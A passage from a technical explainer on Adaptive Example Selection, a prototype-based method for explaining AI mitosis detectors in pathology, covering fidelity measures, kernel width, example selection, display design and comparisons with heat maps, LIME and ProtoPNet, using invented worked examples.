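The score is above 0.5, so the verdict is "mitotic figure". The mitotic prototype supports it with 0.326, and the non-mitotic prototype contradicts it with 0.176.

The approximated decision boundary is at 1.11, where the two contributions cancel. It is slightly nearer the non-mitotic prototype because the mitotic one has the larger weight. A cell at 1.2 would score 0.46 and fall on the other side. With the same weights, the negatively weighted prototype would now support the verdict and the positively weighted one would contradict it.

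### When the sign and the label disagree

The network's scores determine the sign of a weight, so the sign can conflict with the pathologists' label. Suppose the pathologists had labelled the cell at position 2 as a mitotic figure and the network had wrongly scored it 0.20. Its weight would still be −0.361, and the display could present an image labelled "mitotic figure" as evidence that the new cell is not dividing. This would look strange, but it would usefully show the pathologist that the network has made a mistake on a similar cell.

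A negative weight can also be a side effect of the arithmetic. Suppose two prototypes are close together, at positions 0 and 0.5, with network scores of 0.90 and 0.70. The network classifies both as mitotic, but their weights are 1.01 and −0.69. The first prototype alone would make the approximation too high at 0.5, so the second gets a negative weight to lower it. If AES labelled prototypes by the sign of the weight alone, it would present the second as evidence against a mitotic figure. Developers can prevent this by keeping prototypes well apart or by restricting the sign that each one may have.

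### Measuring fidelity

A common measure of fidelity to the network's scores is R², which compares the approximation's errors with those of a very simple rival that gives every cell the average score:

R² = 1 − Σ(*p*ⱼ − *g*ⱼ)² / Σ(*p*ⱼ − *p̄*)²

Here *p*ⱼ is the network's score for a cell, *g*ⱼ is the approximation, and *p̄* is the network's average score over all the test cells. A perfect approximation has an R² of 1. According to the documentation for GEMSEO, an engineering software library, a fit starts to look very good at an R² of about 0.9, and a negative R² means a constant would fit better.

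In the example, suppose the network's scores for three new cells are as follows:

| Position of cell | Network's score | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 1.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Before rounding, the squared errors add up to 0.00185. The network's average score is 0.623, and the squared differences between its scores and that average add up to 0.1249. R² is therefore 1 − 0.00185/0.1249, or about 0.985.

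R² depends heavily on the choice of test cells. The weights were chosen so that the approximation exactly equals the network's score at the two prototypes, so an R² calculated only on those prototypes would be 1 however the network scored other cells. A meaningful test needs cells that were not used in the fit.

It also needs enough borderline cells. Suppose half the test cells score 0.98 and half score 0.02, and the approximation gives 0.90 and 0.10. Every error is 0.08, and R² is 0.97. If the network's scores were spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.65, errors of the same size would give an R² of −0.92. Most candidates in a tumour are easy to classify, so R² over all of them may be high even if the approximation works poorly on the cells a pathologist would want explained. The average error in points of confidence, reported separately for borderline cells, would be easier to interpret.

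Even on suitable cells, very different explanations can have the same R². If the baseline in the worked example were 0.1 instead of 0.5, R² on the same three cells would still be 0.985. But the weights would change to 0.801 and −0.008, and the non-mitotic prototype would lower the score of the cell at 0.8 by only 0.004, instead of 0.176. When the baseline is 0.1, a prototype that scores 0.20 is little evidence against mitosis. A pathologist would see substantial contradicting evidence with the 0.5 baseline and almost none with the 0.1 baseline, so a high R² does not show that an explanation is right.

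Banik and colleagues claim that AES approximates the confidence surface "with high fidelity" and support this with a number, but the indexed abstract has the placeholder "[Formula: see text]" in its place. The placeholder suggests that the number was typeset as mathematics, so it could be an R² value, a correlation or an average error. The abstract also omits how many cells the test used, how the researchers chose them and whether they kept them out of the fit, so even an R² of 0.99 would be hard to interpret.

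### Why the fit is only local

A few kernels cannot reproduce the whole confidence surface, but AES only has to approximate it near the cell being explained. Banik and colleagues describe the approximation as local and the explanations as "case-specific", which implies that each new cell has its own prototypes and probably its own weights. A formula that works well around one cell may be badly wrong for another.

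The fit should be worst where labelled cells are sparse. In the worked example, a cell at position 6 is so far from both prototypes that they contribute almost nothing, and the approximation returns the baseline of 0.50. The network's own score could be 0.02 or 0.98. A pathologist might read the 0.50 as uncertainty in the network, but it appears only because there is no similar cell for comparison. The problem is milder for a cell at −1. This cell lies beyond the mitotic prototype, on the side away from the non-mitotic one, and may be an even clearer mitotic figure, but its approximated score falls to 0.77 because it is farther from the nearest prototype.

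Domain shift makes this more likely. If a new scanner changes the colours enough to move every cell's feature vector, all the cells on the slide may be far from the labelled collection. The detector is also least reliable on such slides, so AES would explain its scores worst when a pathologist had most reason to question them. The software could at least show the network's score, the approximation and the similarity of the nearest prototype, and warn the pathologist when the two scores differ widely or the similarity is low.

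A limited collection also makes the explanation depend on which cells happen to be in it. Suppose the non-mitotic prototype at 2 were missing and the nearest substitute were at 2.5, with a score of 0.10. The approximated score of the cell at 0.8 would rise from 0.65 to 0.71, about as far from the network's 0.68 as before, but the contradicting evidence would shrink from 0.176 to 0.099.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) describes a way to measure this kind of instability when an explanation is built from a fixed sample of a model's outputs. The method uses bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the available data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result for each one. In simulations, its intervals balanced being narrow with containing the true value better than those from classical regression or existing Bayesian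 methods. Pattern Computer can run its own detector on as many images as it likes, so it isn't limited to a fixed sample of outputs. But only labelled images can be prototypes, and bootstrapping the labelled images would show how much a prototype's contribution depends on chance.

### Choosing the kernel width

The width σ determines which cells count as similar. de Souza, Batista and Silva, in *A New Heuristic for Radius Estimation in RBF Neural Networks*, call estimating it one of the most crucial tasks in training an RBF network. *Learning a robust shape parameter for RBF approximation* notes that the best setting depends on the problem, and that people often find it by trial and error. In the worked example, changing only the width has these effects on the cell at 0.8, whose network score is 0.68:

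| Width σ | Mitotic prototype | Non-mitotic prototype | Approximated score | R² on the three cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.011 | −0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 1 | +0.326 | −0.176 | 0.65 | 0.985 |
| 5 | +4.520 | −4.398 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

When the kernel is too narrow, each prototype affects only its immediate surroundings, and the approximation stays near the baseline everywhere else. When it is too wide, the two prototypes are almost equally similar to every cell, so the fit can separate them only with very large weights that nearly cancel. The wide kernel's R² of 0.90 is very good by GEMSEO's rule of thumb, but a pathologist could not make sense of contributions of +4.5 and −4.4 to a score that cannot exceed 1. A developer who chose the width by R² alone could miss this problem if the candidate widths were less extreme.

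A single kernel width may also not suit the whole surface. A narrow kernel can capture small changes in the score where labelled cells are dense, but where they are sparse, the kernel must be wider to include any prototypes.

### Too many dimensions

Near cells are harder to tell from far ones with a thousand features than with one, because the distances can become almost equal. If each feature varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two randomly chosen cells are about 44.7 apart, and around 95 per cent of pairs are between 42.7 and 46.7 apart. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 would give every pair a similarity of practically zero. Widening it to 44.7 would give a similarity of 0.63 at a distance of 42.7 and 0.58 at 46.7, so a near prototype would count only slightly more than a distant one.

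The problem is less severe with real feature vectors. Training groups cells of the same class together, and many features are correlated, so cells differ meaningfully in far fewer directions than there are features. One way to reduce the remaining problem is to shorten the list of features before measuring distances.

Shortening the list can also remove information that the confidence score depends on. Principal component analysis, a common method, keeps the directions in which the images vary most. On slides from several laboratories, those directions may reflect stain and scanner more than the shape of the chromosomes. If the confidence score changes along a discarded direction, cells with very different scores will end up close together, and no choice of weights or width will make the approximation fit them both.

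## How the examples are chosen and shown

A labelled collection can contain thousands of cells, but a pathologist has time to look at only a few. AES has to find a few whose scores, combined by the radial basis function fit, come close to the detector's score for the new cell. Banik and colleagues call the chosen images a "sparse set", and *Adaptive Example Selection* describes them as "most informative to a given classification". Neither abstract specifies how many images AES shows, how it searches for them or when it stops adding them. The procedure described here is reconstructed from standard techniques, so Pattern Computer's may differ at any step.

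### The pool and the search

AES starts with a pool of labelled cells. The software runs the detector on each cell and stores the cell's feature vector, confidence score and pathologists' label. For example, the training data from the 2021 MIDOG challenge would make a pool of 4,435 cells. The pool can exclude ordinary nuclei, because the detector rejects them easily and their feature vectors would rarely be close to that of a doubtful cell.

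Kasemtaweechok and Suwannik (2019) write in *Adaptive geometric median prototype selection method for k-nearest neighbors classification* that classifying a case by its most similar neighbours in a large collection takes a lot of storage, is slow, and is very sensitive to noise. Storage and speed hardly matter here, because at a thousand numbers per cell the whole pool fits in about 18 megabytes, and comparing a new cell with all of it takes a few million subtractions. Noise is a more serious problem because some of the labels will be wrong.

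Training pushes the detector's scores for labelled cells towards 0 or 1, so a pool of training images would contain few cells with intermediate scores. Those cells are the most useful for explaining a borderline case, and labelled images kept out of training should supply more of them.

When the pathologist selects a new cell, the software finds its neighbourhood, the cells in the pool with the closest feature vectors. Taking the nearest fifty of each class would guarantee some non-mitotic candidates, whereas the nearest hundred overall might all be mitotic if the selected cell is a clear mitotic figure.

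### Keeping the set small

Forward selection is a common way to choose a few images from the neighbourhood. The software tries each candidate alone, fits its weight, and measures how far the approximation is from the detector's scores across the neighbourhood. It keeps the candidate with the smallest error. It then tries adding each remaining candidate to those already chosen, refits the weights, and keeps the best, repeating this step until it meets a stopping rule.

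Another way is to fit all the candidates at once and penalise large weights. The software looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ *k*ⱼ (*p*(*z*ⱼ) − *g*(*z*ⱼ))² + λ Σ |*w*ᵢ|

The left-hand term is the least-squares error, and the right-hand term adds a penalty proportional to the absolute value of each weight. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes those images from the explanation, and a larger λ removes more of them. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, so the display would understate how much each image contributes unless a developer refitted them without the penalty.

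Karolczak (2025) compares finding prototypes to the k-medoids problem, in which software picks real cases that are as close as possible to all the others. Distances can come from the model's internal representation, as they would in AES. K-medoids summarises a collection well but ignores the scores. If 90 of the 100 cells in a neighbourhood are similar mitotic figures, most of the chosen examples may come from those 90 and miss where the score starts to fall. The method would be more useful for thinning a very large pool in advance.

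If the software sets the weights by least squares, adding an image can never increase the error on the cells used in the fit, so the software can't wait for that error to rise before it stops adding images. A developer could set a maximum, such as six images, or require each new image to reduce the error by at least 10 per cent. It would be more reliable to measure the error on nearby cells kept out of the fit and stop when it no longer falls.

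### Why the nearest images are not always the best

The preprint's phrase "most informative" suggests that AES does not simply show the most similar images, although Pattern Computer describes the examples as ones that "mirror newly classified cases". The worked example shows how the most informative images can differ from the most similar ones. It had a mitotic prototype at position 0, which the network scored 0.90, and a non-mitotic prototype at position 2, which it scored 0.20. Suppose the pool also contains a second mitotic figure at position 0.1, perhaps a neighbour of the first on the same slide, and the network also scores it 0.90.

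The new cell is at 0.8, so its nearest neighbours are the two mitotic figures, at distances of 0.7 and 0.8, while the non-mitotic image is 1.2 away. The table compares the possible sets, each with the same kernel and baseline as before but with refitted weights. The errors are for the same three cells, at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4.

| Images in the set | Approximated score at 0.8 (network: 0.68) | Total squared error on the three cells |
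|---|---|---|
| None (baseline only) | 0.50 | 0.171 |
| Mitotic at 0 | 0.79 | 0.103 |
| Non-mitotic at 2 | 0.35 | 0.296 |
| Mitotic at 0 and 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.113 |
| Mitotic at 0, non-mitotic at 2 | 0.65 | 0.002 |
| All three | 0.72 | 0.006 |

When the second mitotic image is added, the two images share the weight that one had alone, and the approximation moves slightly further from the network's score. Adding the non-mitotic image instead lowers the approximation from 0.79 to 0.65 and removes about 98 per cent of the remaining error.

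Most of that improvement comes from the slope. Between positions 0.4 and 1.4, the network's score falls by 0.49. With only the mitotic prototype at position 0, the approximation falls by 0.22, because only growing distance lowers it. Adding the non-mitotic prototype increases that fall to 0.44. Mitotic images with positive weights can't bring the approximation below the baseline of 0.5 on their own, so they could never explain a verdict of "not mitotic".

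The non-mitotic image is also the worst choice on its own, with a larger error than the baseline. Software that scored each image separately and kept the top two would therefore choose the two near-duplicates. Forward selection avoids this by evaluating each candidate together with the images already chosen. Here it would pick the mitotic image at 0, then the non-mitotic one, and then stop, because adding the third image increases the error.

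Adding the third image would also make the signs of the weights misleading again, as can happen when prototypes are too close together. To match all three scores exactly, the fit gives the mitotic image at 0 a weight of −0.95 and its near-duplicate a weight of 1.41.

The set of examples that gives the best fit may not be the best one for a pathologist. An image can do a lot to determine the slope while looking quite different from the new cell, and a pathologist may reasonably wonder why it is there. Searching only within the neighbourhood limits this problem but can't remove it, because the network's measure of similarity may not match what a person sees.

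### What the pathologist sees

In the simplest version of the display, the new cell appears beside its prototypes, each with its label and its contribution to the score. Banik and colleagues expect clinicians to use the images to visualise the model's reasoning, assess its uncertainty and "conduct contrastive analyses", which means asking why the cell received one classification instead of the other. Four invented cells show how this might work with the two prototypes from the example:

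| New cell | Position | Approximated score | Mitotic prototype | Non-mitotic prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mitotic figure | 0.1 | 0.89 | +0.45 | −0.06 |
| Borderline cell | 1.0 | 0.55 | +0.27 | −0.22 |
| Apoptotic body, wrongly scored high | 0.3 | 0.84 | +0.43 | −0.09 |
| Cell unlike any in the pool | 6.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the clear mitotic figure, the display mostly confirms what the pathologist can already see. The borderline cell is more interesting because there is substantial evidence both for and against mitosis. The pathologist can decide whether the cell's outline is closer to the ragged edge of the mitotic prototype or the smooth edge of the non-mitotic one.

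The explanation for the apoptotic body looks nearly as convincing as the one for the clear mitotic figure. AES approximates the detector's score, so when the detector is confidently wrong, the numbers in the explanation will also strongly favor the wrong answer. The pathologist has to catch the mistake by noticing that the cell has smooth, round balls of DNA and the mitotic prototype does not. This is easier if the non-mitotic prototype is also an apoptotic body. If it is a squashed nucleus, the pathologist has no apoptotic body on the screen to compare the cell with.

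The borderline cell and the unfamiliar cell have similar approximated scores, but only the borderline cell has real evidence on both sides. The pathologist can see this difference only if the display shows the actual size of the contributions.

*A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound* describes a display that shows six prototypes for each case, chosen from the benign and malignant candidates with the highest contributions, each with a normalised contribution score. Showing both classes every time makes cases easy to compare, but normalising can make a minute contribution look decisive. If AES converted its contributions to shares of a total, the borderline cell would have 55 per cent for mitosis and 45 per cent against, while the unfamiliar cell would have almost 100 per cent against, because its only measurable contribution is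 a minute one from the non-mitotic prototype.

Showing a fixed number of images per class can similarly mislead. Three mitotic and three non-mitotic images beside a clear mitotic figure make the evidence look evenly split, even if the non-mitotic images contribute almost nothing. Sizing each image's border or bar in proportion to its contribution would help.

The pathologist also needs a way to open explanations for cells the detector rejected. A sample image in *Scalable and Efficient Deep Learning-Based Pipeline for Mitotic Detection and Analysis* marks accepted candidates in green and rejected ones in red, with the first network's score above each. If AES used a display like this, a pathologist could click a red cell to see which look-alikes outweighed the mitotic prototypes.

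### Changing the threshold

The decision threshold, one of the controls the preprint describes, changes the verdict on a candidate but not the detector's score. In the earlier grading example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would exclude a fifteenth candidate that scored 0.55 and lower the tumour from grade 3 to grade 2, even though the slide is the same. A laboratory would therefore need to choose its threshold in advance and use it for every patient.

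Changing the threshold can also make the explanation inconsistent with the verdict. For the borderline cell, the mitotic prototype contributes +0.27 and the non-mitotic one −0.22. At a threshold of 0.6, the verdict becomes "not mitotic", so the mitotic prototype now contradicts the verdict more strongly than the non-mitotic one supports it, which makes no sense to someone reading the display.

This happens because the contributions start from a baseline of 0.5, which is no longer the threshold. If the software moves the baseline to 0.6 and refits the weights, the contributions become +0.22 and −0.27. The approximated score is still 0.55, but the contribution with the larger size, −0.27, now matches the verdict.

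Other software for counting mitotic figures has similar controls. In a tool for meningiomas, which are tumours of the membranes around the brain, users can set the AI's sensitivity and display between one and five hotspots. *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology* recommends using a highly sensitive setting and having pathologists make the final decision on every cell. AES would suit this arrangement because a low threshold produces many false alarms. The examples might help pathologists reject these, though pathologists would also have many more explanations to read.

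### Changing the prototypes

Choosing different prototypes should affect only the explanation, because the detector has already calculated its score. In some other systems, the prototypes determine the classification. *Domain Transfer in Histopathology using Multi-ProtoNets with Interactive Prototype Adaptation* describes one that applies a network trained on colon tissue to tissue from the urinary tract. The system compares new tissue with either one prototype per class or one for each example that a pathologist has marked, so a pathologist who changes the examples may also change the classification.

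The press release's promise that clinicians can "adjust decision-making parameters" blurs this distinction. If Pattern Computer's software used the approximated score for its verdict, the choice of prototypes could change the verdict. Removing the non-mitotic prototype raises the borderline cell's approximated score from 0.55 to 0.74, enough to count it as mitotic even at a threshold of 0.6. Keeping the detector's own score for the verdict would be much safer.

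Pathologists have good reasons to want to choose the examples themselves. Someone examining a canine mast cell tumour may prefer examples from the same tumour, and someone who suspects apoptosis may want to see the nearest apoptotic body. A pathologist may also want to replace a prototype that is out of focus or mislabelled.

A pathologist who already believes that the cell is dividing can also remove the images that suggest otherwise. Replacing the non-mitotic prototype with another mitotic figure would make the evidence look one-sided, and the pathologist might feel more confident without having learned anything about the cell. If the display included the fit, the pathologist could see that it had worsened, because the approximation would be 0.74 or more while the detector's score would still be about 0.55. The software could also require at least one contradicting image and display its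 original selection beside the pathologist's.

In their review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) use "contestability" to mean the ability of pathologists and patients to inspect, challenge, override or appeal a model's output. Their example is a pathologist who overrides an AI's grade for a prostate tumour, records the disagreement in the report and triggers a review. The AES controls let users inspect and adjust the explanation, but neither abstract mentions a record of the changes. With such a record, a colleague reviewing the case could see that someone had removed an apoptotic body from the explanation before accepting the cell as mitotic.

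### Wrong labels in the pool

Pathologists often disagree about mitotic figures, as Ganz and colleagues note, so any large pool will contain some doubtful labels. A wrong label should not change the verdict in AES, as it can in a nearest-neighbour classifier, because the fit uses the detector's scores instead of the labels. But the caption under the picture will be wrong, and the pathologist may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

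A rule that balances the classes could make mislabelled examples much more common. Suppose that 2 per cent of the 2,714 look-alikes in the MIDOG pool, about 54 cells, are really mitotic figures. A random sample would seldom include them. But the network probably represents them much as it represents other mitotic figures, so they are likely to come first when the software looks for the "non-mitotic" images closest to a clear mitotic figure. The pathologist would then see an obvious mitotic figure labelled as a look-alike.

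Using only the cells on which every pathologist agreed would remove many mistakes, but also many of the borderline cells that AES needs near the decision boundary. Keeping the disputed cells and showing the votes, such as "mitotic, 2 of 3", would give the pathologist more information.

Because the pool is labelled with the help of the PHH3 stain, a prototype could be correctly labelled as mitotic and still look unconvincing to a pathologist who sees only the H&E version.

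### Rare forms missing from the pool

AES can show only examples that are in its pool. Some tumour cells divide abnormally, for example by pulling their chromosomes towards three poles instead of two. Pathologists call these atypical mitotic figures, and the *Scalable and Efficient* pipeline has a separate network to distinguish them from normal ones. If the pool has no three-poled figures, AES will explain a new one with whatever is closest by the network's measure, which might be a normal mitotic figure or a clump of dying cells.

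A large pool can still have poor coverage, because most of it may come from a few tumours with many mitotic figures. In Ivan and colleagues' work, the number of mitotic cells varied so much between images that they added up the results from all the images before calculating an F1 score. Their software separates mitotic cells from "imposters", then sorts the mitotic ones by phase. Developers could use such phase labels to check a pool for gaps before using it.

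Thinning the pool can create new gaps. If an unusual form makes up 1 cell in 200, k-medoids can leave it out with little effect on the total distance, because most of that total comes from the other 199 cells. Developers would do better to thin the common forms and keep every rare one. Even then, a single three-poled figure from one scanner may be far from a similar cell scanned on another, and AES might not retrieve it.

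## How it differs from other ways of explaining image classifiers

Unlike AES, most other explanation methods either need no pool of labelled cells or build the examples into the network. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* distinguishes systems designed to be interpretable from explanations added to a finished model. AES is an added explanation, so a hospital could keep its existing detector, but the explanation only approximates what that detector does.

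Take the doubtful candidate from the earlier grading example, which the detector scores at 0.55. Each method would give the pathologist something different to look at:

| Method | What the pathologist sees | Does it change the network? | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The areas of the image that affected the score | No | What it was about those areas that mattered |
| LIME | The segments of the image that the score depends on | No | The same, and how far the answer depends on the way software hides the segments |
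| Nearest-neighbour retrieval | Labelled cells that the network represents similarly | No | How those cells relate to the score |
| Learned prototypes | Parts of training images that the cell resembles | Yes | What the resemblance consists of |
| Pathologists' vocabulary | Named features, such as a ragged outline | Yes, and it needs new labels | Why the network found the feature |
| AES | Labelled cells, with their contributions to an approximated score | No | Which part of the cell mattered |

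### Heat maps

A heat map colours an image according to how much each part contributed to the network's output. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, usually uses the backbone's last grid of filter responses. For each filter, it calculates how much the total for "mitotic figure" would rise if the filter responded more strongly, and multiplies the filter's responses by that number. It then adds up the results across filters at each grid position, sets negative sums to zero and stretches the grid over the image.

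For the doubtful cell, the result would probably be a warm patch over the nucleus. A nucleus covers only about two grid positions in each direction, so the patch could not separate the edge of the chromosomes, which the pathologist most wants to know about, from their middle.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces a finer map. It starts with the network's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, their shares are 0.9 and −0.3. Eventually every pixel has a share, typically shown in red if it favours the class and blue if it counts against it. The red and blue pixels are a little like the supporting and contradicting prototypes in AES, except that they are parts of the cell being classified.

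In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues used LRP to look for mistakes that accuracy figures don't reveal. In one experiment, they painted a 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every image of cancer, in a colour close to those of the H&E stain. A network trained on these images reached 100 per cent accuracy in testing. The heat map of a single image was enough to show that the network relied on the square.

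AES would probably have missed this. The nearest labelled images would have been other cancer images with the same barely visible square, and they would have looked to a pathologist like good examples of cancer.

In another experiment, they left dead (necrotic) tissue out of the training images. The heat maps then showed the network treating large parts of the necrotic tissue as cancer. They revealed this error without labelled examples of necrosis, whereas AES could show a necrotic example only if the pool contained one.

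Heat maps have a different weakness. They highlight regions without showing why the regions matter or what visual pattern the model relies on, as Bhattacharyya, Dutta and Mitra (2026) point out in *Adaptive Prototype-Based Interpretable Grading of Prostate Cancer*. A mitotic figure and an apoptotic body both contain dark, condensed DNA, so a warm patch over the nucleus is compatible with either. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, also warn of confirmation bias. A pathologist who already thinks the cell is dividing can easily take the patch as confirmation.

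A pathologist could use the two kinds of explanation together. If the software drew an LRP map on the doubtful cell and on each AES prototype, the pathologist could check whether the network had responded to the same structure in all of them.

### Local surrogate models

LIME needs only the network's inputs and outputs. Software divides the image into segments, hides random combinations of them, runs the network on each altered image and fits a simple formula to the scores. For the doubtful cell, with invented numbers, the formula might be:

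score ≈ 0.10 + 0.35 (dark centre) + 0.15 (outline) − 0.05 (rest of the cell)

The formula includes each term only when its segment is visible. It gives 0.55 when every segment is visible and 0.40 when the outline is hidden. The pathologist learns that the outline matters, but not whether the network responded to its raggedness or just to its darkness.

Histology researchers have used the method on larger structures. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases* applies it to a network that detects cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Hiding segments is less suited to single cells. A cell with a grey hole in place of its nucleus is unlike anything in the training images, so the detector's score for it may not be meaningful. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also say that methods that hide parts of an image are slow, because the network has to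 process each image many times.

AES is also a local surrogate, since it fits a simple formula to the detector's scores around one cell. However, the terms of its formula are other cells instead of segments of that cell. Real cells are more natural test inputs than cells with holes in them, though they may differ more from the cell being explained.

Both methods depend on the size of the neighbourhood the software uses. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) reports fitting simple models to neighbourhoods of different sizes. As the neighbourhood grew, the models tended to become less accurate, and one feature's coefficient changed from positive to negative. If that happened in AES, the same prototype could support a verdict in a small neighbourhood and contradict it in a larger one.

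### Retrieving the nearest cells

The simplest alternative to AES would use the same pool of labelled cells but fit no weights, so no image could get a weight with a misleading sign. Software would find, say, the five cells in the pool whose feature vectors are closest to the doubtful cell's and show them with their labels. If three were mitotic figures and two were look-alikes, the pathologist could tell that the network represents the doubtful cell as something in between.

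The drawback is that the labels don't explain the score. If three of the five examples are mitotic figures, a reader might expect a score of 0.6, but the detector could have scored the cell at 0.95, and the display wouldn't show why the two differ.

A slightly better version would average the detector's scores for the retrieved cells, giving more weight to more similar cells. In the worked example with prototypes at positions 0 and 2, this average gives the cell at 0.8 a score of 0.62, compared with 0.65 from the radial basis function fit and 0.68 from the network. Over the three test cells, its R² is 0.85, compared with 0.985 for the fit. But the average does better for the cell at −1, which lies beyond the mitotic prototype. It gives that cell 0.89, close to the prototype's own score, while the fit drops to 0.77. These numbers are invented, so they can't show which method is better on real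 cells, but the average seems to be a serious alternative to the fit.

Retrieval and AES both depend on which images the network represents as similar. A network trained only on everyday photographs might group cells by colour, for example. *Explainable prototype-based image classification using adaptive feature extractors in medical images* (Vasconcellos, Tavora and colleagues, 2025) uses feature extractors that adapt to the data. If AES takes its feature vectors from the detector, they come from a network that has at least been trained to detect mitotic figures.

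### Networks built around prototypes

ProtoPNet (Prototypical Part Network) compares an image with examples as part of classifying it. The backbone turns the image into a grid, and a further layer compares each grid position with stored vectors called prototypes, each of which belongs to a class. The network keeps only the best match for each prototype, so a prototype can represent part of an image, such as an edge, rather than a whole cell.

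Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues (2021), in *ProtoMIL*, give the formula for similarity, where *d* is the distance and ε is a very small number:

similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

Suppose part of the doubtful cell has a squared distance of 0.5 from a mitotic prototype, and another part has a squared distance of 0.62 from a non-mitotic one. The similarities are 1.10 and 0.96. With the standard starting weights, a class's total is the sum of the similarities to its own prototypes minus half the similarities to the other class's prototypes. The total is 1.10 − 0.48 = 0.62 for "mitotic figure" and 0.96 − 0.55 = 0.41 for "not mitotic". The difference of 0.21 gives a score of 0.55.

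ProtoPNet learns its prototypes, but during training it regularly replaces each one with the closest patch from a training image of the same class, so that the pathologist can see it as a piece of real tissue. Its prototypes therefore differ less from AES prototypes than one might expect of learned prototypes.

ProtoPNet's explanation is exact, unlike the approximation in AES, because the network calculates its score from the image's similarities to the prototypes. But ProtoPNet can't explain an existing detector. Developers have to train a new one, which may be less accurate, and its prototypes may be poor.

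The prototypes turned out badly when Choukali, Amirani and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification*, tried ProtoPNet on BreakHis, a public collection of breast tumour images. The task was to separate benign from malignant tumours. Three pathologists first checked the 1,995 images taken at the lowest magnification and rejected 426 as mislabelled.

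ProtoPNet was about 85 per cent accurate on one of the collection's five standard splits, but its prototypes were poor. With one prototype per class, the malignant one showed medically irrelevant tissue. With two per class, three of the four were irrelevant. With ten per class, most were duplicates, leaving only two distinct prototypes in each class, and the malignant ones were still irrelevant. The pathologists considered the results unacceptable.

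Choukali and colleagues suspected that two classes made the task too easy to solve with shortcuts. They tested this by training ProtoPNet on photographs of birds. With 2 species, it learned irrelevant prototypes. With 50, where the background is little help in telling the species apart, it learned distinct and fairly relevant ones.

Their solution was to create more classes. They used a clustering algorithm to divide the benign and malignant images into groups that another network represented similarly, then trained ProtoPNet to recognise the groups. At the end, software converts the predicted group back to benign or malignant. Three pathologists, who did not know which method had produced each prototype, rated relevance from 0 to 3. The table gives the averages over all five splits, with relevance as a percentage of the maximum rating:

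| Version | Accuracy | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Original ProtoPNet | 80.9% | 59.3% |
| 2 groups per class | 88.3% | 73.5% |
| 4 groups per class | 86.6% | 67.9% |
| 8 groups per class | 84.2% | 77.6% |

The grouping clearly helped, although the improvements reported in the abstract, 8 per cent in accuracy and 18 per cent in relevance, come from different versions. The original network was also unstable, and when Choukali and colleagues trained it three times with the same design, the relevance of its malignant prototypes was 4, 63 and 71 per cent.

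Mitosis detection also usually has two classes, so a ProtoPNet for mitotic figures might have the same trouble. AES avoids irrelevant-looking prototypes because each one is an image of a labelled cell, but this can also hide a detector's reliance on the background. When ProtoPNet relies on the background, its prototypes show background, and a pathologist can see that something is wrong. An AES prototype would still show a convincing mitotic figure even if the detector had responded to the tissue beside it.

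### Checking whether people recognise the prototypes

*CountXplain* (Mohammed, Tavanapong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar design to counting cells. It starts with a network that estimates cell density at each point of an image, and adds prototypes for cells and for background. At each point, the software multiplies each prototype's similarity by a learned weight and adds the results to get the density. It then sums the densities to get the count. A version trained on mitotic figures could show how much each prototype added to the count at the doubtful cell.

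The prototypes did not reduce accuracy. On two public sets of microscope images, the network's average errors were 2.59 and 3.42 cells per image with prototypes, compared with 2.61 and 3.49 without them.

To see whether the prototypes made sense, Mohammed and colleagues showed 24 images to three experts, each with more than two years' experience of counting cells under a microscope. A red box in each image marked a region that closely matched a prototype. The experts said whether the region contained a cell or something else, and rated how easy the question was from 1 to 3, with 3 the easiest. Agreement averaged 97.25 per cent for both cell and background prototypes. The average ease rating was 2.69 for cells and 3 for background.

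The percentages are less precise than they look, since they could come from 12 images of each kind with one dissenting answer in each group. Telling a cell from empty background is also much easier than telling a mitotic figure from an apoptotic body, so a similar survey of AES prototypes would probably find more disagreement.

Another experiment by Mohammed and colleagues is more relevant to AES. They removed the part of the training that ties cell prototypes to cells and background prototypes to background. The counting error on one set hardly changed, at 2.60, but several background prototypes looked like cells. A network can evidently count well with prototypes that would mislead anyone who looked at them, so developers have to check the prototypes separately from the accuracy.

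### Correcting the network by hand

Prototype methods can also handle whole slides. Rymarczyk and colleagues' ProtoMIL divides a slide into patches, compares each patch with prototypes, and combines the similarities, giving more weight to the patches that appear most important. It needs only one label per slide, which is called multiple instance learning. On a small collection of 58 breast images, its accuracy was 76.7 per cent, slightly above the best competitor's 75.1, but on 100 colon images it was 81.3 per cent, below the best competitor's 90.8. A suspected mitotic figure would be one small part of one patch, so this design suits questions about the tumour better than questions about a single cell.

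A different system with the same name lets people remove what the network should not be using. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each patch with a small number of features, or concepts. Of 2,048 possible concepts, 74 were active somewhere in the 7.7 million training patches, and an average patch used about 10. The software illustrates each concept with the ten patches that activate it most strongly, and a pathologist can name it. The pathologist who examined the concepts judged that 75 per cent of those found in a collection of breast cancer slides had a single clear meaning, as did 86 per cent of those found in a collection of prostate slides.

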